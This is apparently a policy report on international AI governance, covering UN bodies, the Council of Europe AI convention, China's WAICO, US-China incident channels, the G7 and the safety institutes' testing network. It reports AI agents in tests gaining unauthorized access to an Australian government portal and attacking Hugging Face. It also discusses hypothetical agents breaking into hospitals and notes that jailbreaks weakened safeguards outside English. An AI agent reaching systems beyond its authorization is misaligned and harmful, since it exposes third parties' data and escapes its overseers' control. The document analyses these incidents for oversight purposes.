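Latvia held the Council's presidency in November. Its ambassador told reporters that the Council did not intend to set up a global regulatory framework and that this task remained with the Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. But Latvia and Greece created an informal expert group on emerging threats, which was due to meet for the first time that month.

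Frederick Humphries, a Microsoft executive, told the Council in a debate on 24 November that the median time between discovering a security weakness and having a working attack had fallen below 24 hours, as reported in EconoTimes' *Microsoft executive says AI is shortening response time to attacks* (2026). When its members were unusually united after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council passed its main counter-terrorism resolution in 17 days, which is fast by diplomatic standards. Even at that speed, it would respond to AI-assisted attacks long after they had begun.

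### The American case against a UN role

American officials object first on grounds of sovereignty. In February 2026 the US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the UN had not been open about how it chose the Panel's members.

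In September, Trump told the Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, repeated this to the Security Council the next day and added that a "prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Kratsios accepted international dialogue as long as it did not drift towards global governance. He said that Americans would make their own laws through their own representatives and that other countries should do the same.

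This misdescribes the Panel, which summarizes research and cannot regulate anyone. It is more reasonable as a worry about what might come next, since scientific findings often become the basis for rules. The complaint about selection also has some support from other states, given Ukraine's objection and Britain's request for published procedures.

Country-by-country regulation has a gap, however, which became visible on the day Kratsios spoke, when Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access in June to a government portal for health statistics. Australia can legislate for its own people, but it cannot supervise an American company's tests in the United States.

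### The Chinese and G77 case for one

China calls the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" for AI governance. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, argued this when he presented China's resolution in 2024, and pointed to the widening AI gap between developed and developing countries. At the Security Council in September 2026, he asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony", as CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports.

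The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that speaks together with China at the UN, wants "comprehensive international frameworks" that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. It also wants these countries to have equitable access to AI, which it expects would improve their education, health care and other public services.

China risks little by taking this position, because the Assembly cannot bind it and it has a veto in the Council. It also has a direct interest in the talk of monopoly, since Fu used the same occasion in 2024 to attack proposed American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI. The smaller G77 countries have a stronger argument. They will live with the effects of frontier AI, and most of them have no seat in the G7 or in US-China talks. This is a reason to let them take part, but it doesn't show that the forum where they take part could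 control the leading developers.

### The November vote and the EU's objections

The November 2026 vote split the supporters of a UN role. Russia, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, proposed a draft resolution to support the Panel and the Dialogue. Its 13 points affirm the UN's central role in global discussion of AI and leave out military uses. A Russian diplomat said the resolution is also meant to prevent a few companies and states from monopolizing the technology.

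The draft went to the Second Committee, which handles economic questions for the Assembly and includes every member state. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with Brazil, India and China in favour. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Russian media, including 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), give 42. The first figure has the better source, and the difference doesn't affect the result.

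The European Union, which had welcomed the Panel in February, opposed the draft on procedural grounds. Ireland, speaking for the bloc, said that the text departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before states had discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also described their objections as mainly procedural, and Britain said that the text lacked consensus. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Russia denied that it was duplicating existing processes, and its deputy ambassador dismissed the Western objections as tricks to delay important decisions.

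Many of the 57 had voted to appoint the Panel's members nine months earlier, so they can't all be counted as opponents of the Panel. Some may have been voting against Russia as much as against its draft. Mexico voted yes but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Still, the Assembly is now divided on a subject on which it had reached consensus in 2025, and fewer than half its members supported the draft.

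The full Assembly is due to hold the final vote in December. If countries vote as they did in committee, 58% of the yes and no votes would be in favor. That would be enough for a simple majority, but not for the two thirds that an "important question" requires.

### What the UN can carry without the United States

Scientific assessment, a best-shot function, suits the UN best because the Panel can write a good report without an American vote, though it does need American data. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both asked the Security Council for more international cooperation, and their companies could give the Panel evidence without their government's support. It is less certain that they will do so while the White House calls the Panel an overreach.

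The UN can also help share benefits and capacity. China, the European Union and the Gulf states could pay for training and computing power even if the United States gave nothing. The total would be smaller than with American support, because American companies own most computing power.

The UN could also help with part of incident notification. The Dialogue could work on the common definition of an incident that Bengio asked for, and the Panel could study incidents afterwards, but neither can deliver a warning within hours. The public learned of the Australian case from a prime minister's press conference, three months after the agent got in.

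None of the four bodies has the staff or laboratories to evaluate models. Technical standards fit better with specialized organizations, such as the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Verification, chip controls and limits on development all need the cooperation of the United States, which can veto Security Council measures and ignore General Assembly resolutions.

The Panel would be failing in this smaller role if leading companies refused its requests for evidence, or if its members began to divide along national lines. The Dialogue would be failing if its May 2027 session ended with another co-chairs' summary and no common understanding, or if the poorest countries stayed away for lack of money. In the Assembly, the warning sign would be European governments turning against the Panel itself. That test will come by early 2029 at the latest, when the members' terms end and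 the Assembly has to appoint their successors. More American votes against UN resolutions would not be a sign of failure, because the case for the smaller role already assumes them.

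## Two AI treaties: the Council of Europe convention and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Two treaties on AI already have agreed texts and long lists of signatories. The Council of Europe's convention would require its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies or companies develop and use AI. The other treaty creates the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body that would mainly help developing countries gain access to AI. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, and it has not signed the WAICO agreement, which China has ratified. Neither treaty caps training runs or provides for inspections of data centres, so the hardest governance functions would remain undone even if the United States and China joined both.

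### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, adopted the convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, helped negotiate it, but China did not. In the preamble, the Council of Europe (2024) recognises the value of extending cooperation to other states that share its values.

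Article 2 of the Council of Europe convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This covers frontier AI but doesn't single it out. A program that ranks job applicants and an agent that can break into computer networks fall under the same articles. Article 1 requires parties to match their measures to the severity and probability of harm, so a party could impose stricter rules on frontier developers, but it isn't specifically required to.

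Most of the duties are general principles. Parties must keep AI consistent with their human rights obligations (Article 4) and protect democratic processes such as elections (Article 5). Articles 7 to 13 cover matters such as transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability. Under Articles 14 and 15, people whose rights an AI system has seriously affected must be able to get information about the system and complain to an authority.

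Article 16 matters most for frontier AI. It requires parties to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks, including, where appropriate, tests before a system's first use. Each party must also assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but it does not have to impose one, and it judges for itself whether a use is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

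Those three values also determine which risks the convention covers. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon threatens the right to life, so a party could reasonably treat it as covered. But another party could focus on biased hiring software and surveillance, which are closer to the concerns of a human rights body, and still claim to comply.

### How it treats private companies

Article 3 requires parties to apply the convention in full to AI activities by public authorities and by companies acting on their behalf. For other private activity, a party must "address" the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen.

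Suppose the Norwegian tax authority uses a chatbot to answer taxpayers' questions. If Norway were a party to the Council of Europe convention, it would have to apply all the convention's duties to that use. If a company sold the same chatbot to the public, Norway could instead rely on other measures, such as consumer law, as long as they addressed the risks. Norway would state this choice in a declaration, which it could change later.

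This flexibility weakens the convention for frontier AI, because private companies develop nearly all of it. A government reluctant to regulate them could argue that guidance and voluntary commitments are appropriate measures. The argument for the clause is that states with very different laws could accept it, and the United States might not have signed a convention with a stricter rule. Within two years of joining, and periodically afterwards, parties must also report on what they do about private companies, so a government that did nothing would at least have to explain itself to the others.

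Article 33 also allows federal states to reserve the right to take on obligations in line with their division of powers, provided that the convention still applies to the central government. The United States could use this clause to limit what it promised on behalf of states such as California. The convention permits no other reservations.

### Security and research

Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. National defence is outside its scope altogether. A government's use of a model for intelligence work could therefore be exempt, while a hospital's use of the same model would be covered.

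The research exclusion affects frontier companies more directly. Article 3 exempts research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing is done in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A large training run would normally be exempt, as would tests in a properly sealed environment. The testing exception could apply in cases like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because a test that can reach other people's computers can expose their private data. A regulator would have to know how a company had set up its tests to use the exception to prevent harm.

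The convention's application is less clear when a company's staff use a new model before its public release. The convention applies if internal use counts as making the system available. Otherwise, a company could run its most capable agents for months under the research exemption. Parties could settle this in their own laws, but their answers might differ.

The exclusion does not affect Article 25, under which parties are to exchange useful information, as appropriate, about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research. The article could support incident notification, but it sets no deadline and does not define an incident.

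### Too few ratifications

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. As of September 2026, the European Union appeared to be the only signatory to have deposited one. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. The convention therefore needs four more, including at least three from member states.

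The EU's role also makes this harder. The EU signed for its 27 countries, and none of them signed separately on the opening day. If they all leave ratification to the EU, the three members must come from the other 19, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

Three months after the fifth ratification, the convention takes effect on the first day of the next month. If only one state or organization had ratified by September, the earliest possible date is 1 January 2027.

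Ratification has been delayed partly because states must first decide how to treat private companies and set up the independent oversight of compliance that Article 26 requires. The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify, but gave its officials until the end of 2026 to prepare draft legislation for consultation. The EU already had its AI Act when it signed in September 2024, but the European Commission's *ANNEXES to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), part of its proposal that the EU ratify, reached the member governments only in June 2025.

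Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet as a Conference of the Parties. They can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text, hold public hearings and help settle disputes. They cannot fine a government or a company. An amendment takes effect only when every party accepts it, so one party could block a new article on frontier AI.

### WAICO's aims and organs

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025 at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present.

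The law professor Magliveras has analysed the agreement in detail. The aims in Article 2 are to develop AI that is available to all, expand cooperation without discrimination, narrow the gap in access to AI, and address its risks together. Article 3 limits the organization to civilian AI. The organization would match countries that need AI services with countries that can supply them, help build skills, encourage open-source development, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards.

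These are mostly services to members. Magliveras describes no provision that would require China to test a new model, report an incident or restrict a Chinese company. He suggests that WAICO could still produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. That would depend on whether members had agreed to be bound by its decisions, and a mandate to "align and coordinate" is weak evidence that they had.

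WAICO's two organs are a Council of member states, which makes decisions at an annual plenary session, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, the Council may also set up working groups and admit non-members as observers. The United States could therefore follow the work without joining, if the Council agreed.

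Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. That scale has ten classes and one more for the least developed countries. WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gifts do not distort the organization's aims. This safeguard is sensible but would be hard to apply if a large Chinese AI company offered free computing power to members that had little of their own.

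### Counting the votes

The Council needs two thirds of all members for a quorum and decides by consensus. If members cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", two thirds of those present and voting can adopt a decision. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could be enough with 29 members, and one vote with three. Both figures are too low if everyone present votes, because Magliveras rounds fractions down.

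With 29 members, the quorum is 20, because two thirds of 29 is 19.3. If only 20 members take part, a decision needs 14 votes, because two thirds of 20 is 13.3. With three members, the quorum is two, and both must vote in favour.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed at quorum | Votes needed if all attend and vote | Votes against that would block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
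| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

The last column assumes that every member attends and votes.

Abstentions could lower these numbers if WAICO left them out of the count, as the UN General Assembly does. In a three-member Council with two states present, one vote could then decide a matter if the other state abstained. In a 29-member Council with 20 states present, seven votes could be enough if ten states abstained. The Council's rules of procedure will presumably specify whether abstentions count.

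Under these rules, China has no veto. In a three-member organization, the other two could outvote it or meet without it. Koremenos and colleagues would expect the largest contributor to demand more control. China may not need more formal control, because it hosts the headquarters and has far more AI to offer than any other member. A government hoping for access to Chinese models would have a reason not to vote against China.

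### Signatures and ratifications

The 29 original signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37. In November, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told a press conference that 38 countries had become founding members, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026).

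The first 37 countries have about 40% of the world's population. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that they have nearly half of both its territory and its population. A large population is a poor guide to AI capability, and of the countries with notable models in Stanford HAI's count for 2025, only China is among the 37.

"Founding member" is also a looser term than "party", because most of the 38 have so far only signed the agreement, which enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, and three days later Guo described China as the first to ratify. Russia's government followed, and its decree instructs the foreign ministry to notify China, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). China receives the notification as the agreement's depositary.

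Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November 2026 as the date on which both the Russian decree and the agreement took effect. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, and China and Russia account for only two. Its November date is therefore best treated as unconfirmed until a third state is known to have ratified.

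A low threshold lets the organization start quickly but does not guarantee that it will grow. Magliveras warns that its future would be in doubt if few of the other signatories ratified, and that some members might then consider leaving. They would have to pay what they owed and give at least a year's notice, whereas a state can leave the Council of Europe convention in about three to four months.

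China has invited the United States to join the World AI Cooperation Organization. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, made the invitation in an article before the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The invitation required little of China, since membership is open to every state that the Council approves. The United States is unlikely to join an organization based in Shanghai, since its government regards even a UN panel of scientists as an overreach.

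### How WAICO compares with other bodies

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared WAICO with fourteen other international instruments and institutions. They recorded how open each one is to new members, from 0 for a small club to 1 for universal membership. They also rated how strongly each emphasizes certain principles (0, 0.5 or 1), and combined five of the ratings into an index:

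orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means that a body leans towards sovereignty and development, and a negative one that it leans towards rights and safety.

| Body | Orientation | Openness to members | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | Any state |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | +2.0 | 0.40 | Club |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | Any state |
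| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | States with shared values |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | Regional |

Only WAICO and China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, a declaration rather than an organization, combined universal membership with a clear lean towards sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO could anchor a second "pole" in AI governance. They think it will most likely coordinate positions that developing countries could then take to larger forums such as the UN.

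One objection is that the position looks empty because of the cases the paper chose, which leave out the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a body with nearly universal membership that works to close the digital divide. The paper replies that the ITU is a technical agency and not a general body for AI rules. That distinction is fair, but it makes the finding narrower, since a poor country that wants help with AI could already turn to several existing organizations.

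A government can also learn little about frontier AI from the index. Because the index adds rights and safety together, a body devoted to privacy could get the same score as one devoted to preventing dangerous releases. The ratings depend on judgment, and nobody formally tested whether a second team would give the same ones.

The largest limitation is that Guey and colleagues coded WAICO in June 2026, a month before the agreement opened for signature. They had to rely on statements of China's intentions, whereas they had finished texts for others, such as the Council of Europe convention. They gave WAICO one point out of five for formal structure because it had no published charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules or defined membership beyond what China had announced. The July agreement provides for most of these, so WAICO might now score about four on paper, the same as the convention.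 It is unclear whether WAICO has the staff and money to put these provisions into practice.

They did make three predictions that can now be checked against the signatures. They expected members to come mainly from developing countries, which has happened. They expected no political conditions for entry, and Magliveras finds none in the agreement, although the Council can refuse an applicant. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded mainly by advanced democracies. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belonged to that group and have signed the WAICO agreement, so the two overlap slightly.

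### The five questions

| Question | Council of Europe convention | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Which leading states are inside? | None; the United States has only signed | China; the United States has not signed |
| What can it decide, and by what vote? | Recommendations; amendments need every party's acceptance | Council decisions, by consensus or two thirds |
| How fast can it act? | It meets when needed, but amendments could take years | Yearly plenaries, with working groups if the Council creates them |
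| Can it protect secrets? | It has no dedicated channel for them | No known arrangement |
| What follows a breach? | Talks between the parties | No known penalty |

A breach of the convention could have more serious consequences inside a country than between countries. If a public agency used AI to deny people benefits unfairly, those people could use the remedies that Article 14 requires. In Council of Europe member states, they might also be able to take a case to the European Court of Human Rights, which could rule on the underlying human right but not on the AI convention. Neither option would help much against a secret training run, because people cannot complain about a system they don't know exists.

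China could not simply join the convention to balance an American ratification. Once the convention is in force, a state that took no part in the negotiations can join only if every existing party agrees to invite it, so any one party could keep China out. WAICO's open membership avoids this problem, but the agreement requires so little of its members that joining would not show that China was willing to restrain its companies.

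A state can belong to both treaties. Georgia was among the first to sign the convention and later signed the WAICO agreement. It could use the convention as a basis for protecting its citizens' rights and WAICO to gain access to technology. But Georgia has no leading AI company, so its membership in both would not bring the American and Chinese developers under common rules.

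## Small groups: the US-China dialogue, the G7, the summits and the institutes' network

The United States and China share no AI treaty, but in September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Other groups also work without a treaty: the G7, a series of AI summits, the scientists who write the *International AI Safety Report*, and a network of government institutes that test models. These groups can assess risks, compare tests and pass on warnings. None can make a government or company limit what it builds, and most states affected by frontier AI have little influence over these groups.

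### Speed, secrecy and legitimacy

A quarrel between any two states can hold up a decision that needs consensus, and a group of n states contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The US-China dialogue has one pair, the seven G7 countries form 21, and the UN's 193 members form 18,528. A negotiation between the United States and China alone could also cover most of the world's capacity for training frontier models.

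Secrets are also easier to keep in a small group. If each member had an independent 1% chance of leaking a confidential report, the chance of a leak would be about 2% with two members, 10% with ten and 86% with 193. In practice, some members are more trustworthy than others, and the United States and China each most want to keep their AI secrets from the other. A larger group of allies may therefore share more than these two would.

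Small groups have less legitimacy because their decisions can affect countries that had no part in making them. If the United States and China decided, without Kenya, to report only attacks on each other's networks, a Kenyan hospital that an American AI agent had broken into would get no warning. Governments outside the group also have less reason to adopt its rules, especially if they suspect that the members are protecting their lead.

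### The September announcement

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first talks under the new arrangement. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that they took place within the two countries' trade consultations, shortly before Donald Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington. After the summit, each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed.

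The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promised both but called the technology AI. It also said the next exchange would occur in November, whereas the American text said by November.

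Neither passage defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked who would operate each end of the channel, and whether "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

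Some commentators likened the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. That hotline, which opened in 1963, had fixed terminals and operators on duty around the clock, who sent test messages every hour. Neither government has disclosed that the AI channel has any of these yet.

Running the talks alongside trade negotiations gives them powerful sponsors, but it also exposes them to trade disputes. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China threatened countermeasures, but Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days after the restrictions were tightened. The talks may face a harder test on 10 January 2027, when the tariff truce expires, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

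### Whether the November round took place

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be more useful than a general discussion of risk, because each government could compare the other's tests with its own. It would also be more delicate, because a good test for hacking ability reveals what the testers know about hacking.

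The Shenzhen meeting produced less than that in public. The Chinese account recorded a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November. In early December it was unclear whether that round had taken place, and neither government appeared to have published a result.

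Some analysts had told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the round need only produce an initial exchange about recent incidents and safety practices to show that both sides were serious. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed the more demanding topic of what developers must do before they release a system. The two governments could discuss this without inspecting each other's companies, because each would regulate its own.

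### Human control of military decisions

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described it in two ways, saying first that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

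The broader promise would cover a drone's choice of each target, while under the narrower one a commander could approve an operation and then let the drones choose the targets. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the American government has not said whether approving a whole operation would be enough.

The understanding is also missing from every written statement released after the meeting, VOA reported. Xinhua's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), has Xi telling Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", but does not mention weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither government had explained how the rule would work.

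An earlier promise is better documented. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published this at the time. It covers fewer decisions than Bessent's, but a later government can read what its predecessor accepted. Until China confirms the 2026 understanding, the evidence for it is one American official's account.

The understanding could still be useful if officials applied it to specific cases. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA there were too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. Officials could work through some in the dialogue, such as a system mistaking a military exercise for an attack, without disclosing how their weapons work.

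### What a working channel needs

A government can only share incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the United States and China would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires such reports, but it normally gives companies 15 days to file them, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports also go to the state, not to the federal officials who would presumably operate the channel.

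Even a strict reporting deadline helps only once the company has noticed the problem. OpenAI reported in August that it had discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably behind the 11 to 13 July attack on Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese platform instead, China might have spent that week suspecting an American spy agency. A duty to report therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor agents during tests.

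The two governments must also agree on a threshold for reporting incidents. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would apply while an agent was still exploring the hospital's network, whereas Chan's might not apply until the wards had lost their computers. But Triolo's would also produce many more reports, and officials might start ignoring them.

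One solution is to use both. Technical staff could exchange reports of unauthorized access every day and alert senior officials only if serious harm had occurred or was likely. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach the two leaders.

Technical staff are necessary because the receiving government has to decide whether to believe a warning. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A government that had launched an attack could call it an accident. A warning is more credible if it helps the victim stop the agent, for example by listing the accounts and servers the agent is using. Engineers could check such a list within minutes, which diplomats could not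 do on their own.

The same details must also be kept secret, since a list of servers might reveal how an American company runs its tests. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that how long it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could promise to use the reports only for defence, although neither could easily check that the other had kept its promise.

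### The sceptics

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow. The United States is ahead in AI, he says, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes aggressive joint action difficult.

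These arguments are strong against a joint limit on training, which would require the side that expects to gain from the next model to give it up, but weaker against incident warnings. If an American agent accidentally damages a Chinese power grid, the United States will want China to know that it was an accident, whoever is ahead in AI. Even McGuire accepts that dialogue could help the two governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

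The history of US-China hotlines is a better reason for doubt. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon requested a call with China's defence minister, and China declined. The line worked, but China saw an advantage in not answering. An AI channel could fail the same way in a crisis, when a warning would be most valuable.

The arrangement also depends heavily on two leaders. Chan suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve AI talks, so a Chinese breakthrough could make him less willing. Trump's position is unclear. He said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very,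 very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### The G7 and the OECD's questionnaire

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The code's eleven actions include testing models before release, protecting their weights and sharing information about incidents.

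In February 2025 the OECD, an organization of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer standard questions on topics such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and manage incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first round.

The common questions make it easier to compare companies and see which haven't answered, but the OECD does not audit the answers. A company can truthfully report that it tests for biological risks without giving the results, so a reader can't tell whether the tests were any good. A government could make the framework more demanding by requiring large developers to answer, or by checking the answers when it buys their products.

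The US-China channel could also borrow two OECD definitions from 2024. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. In the hospital example, the break-in is a hazard and the failure of the computers is an incident. Two governments that cannot agree on one threshold could set one deadline for hazards and another for incidents.

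China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so they are a poor choice for warnings that China must send or receive. They are better suited to the early work on technical standards and company reporting, where each additional participant helps and American companies already take part.

### The summits

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognized the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies including China's Zhipu AI made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

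The later summits attracted more countries and gave less attention to these dangers. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries endorsed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. In February 2026, more than 80 countries, including all three, endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, which was largely about spreading the benefits of AI. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

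American support for the New Delhi text is therefore weak evidence that the United States would accept common limits. The summits have been more useful as deadlines. Companies wanted something to announce in Seoul, and several governments set up testing institutes around the first two meetings. But summits have no permanent staff to check whether companies keep their commitments, and each host can choose a new theme.

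The Geneva summit could correct some of this without a new treaty. The Swiss hosts could ask each company that signed in Seoul to publish its thresholds and latest test results, and then list the companies that did not. The list would have no legal force, but it would be harder to ignore than another declaration.

### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which makes no policy recommendations. Britain provides its secretariat, and about 100 experts contribute. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the chair and writers decide what goes into the report.

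This gives the writers more freedom than the IPCC's writers have on its best-known summaries, which governments approve line by line. It also means that a government whose nominee commented on the findings has not necessarily accepted them. The United States reportedly declined to back the 2026 edition, but the writers completed it anyway, as one would expect of a best-shot function.

Like the UN's panel, the report's writers cannot demand data from companies about unreleased models. Even with two updates a year, the report will miss some models between editions. It is still well suited to scientific assessment.

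### The institutes' network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The new name drops "safety", as the American institute had already done when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

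The network's joint exercises mainly examine how to test models. In the first, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, performance in several languages and whether it invented facts missing from a text it was given. They found that small differences in method could change the results. For instance, two institutes that test the same model with different instructions may reach different conclusions about how capable it is.

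A second exercise, in 2025, covered two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English and were particularly weak against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around them. The institutes also found that people needed to check the automated scoring. A third exercise tested agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Again, details such as how many attempts an agent was allowed affected the score.

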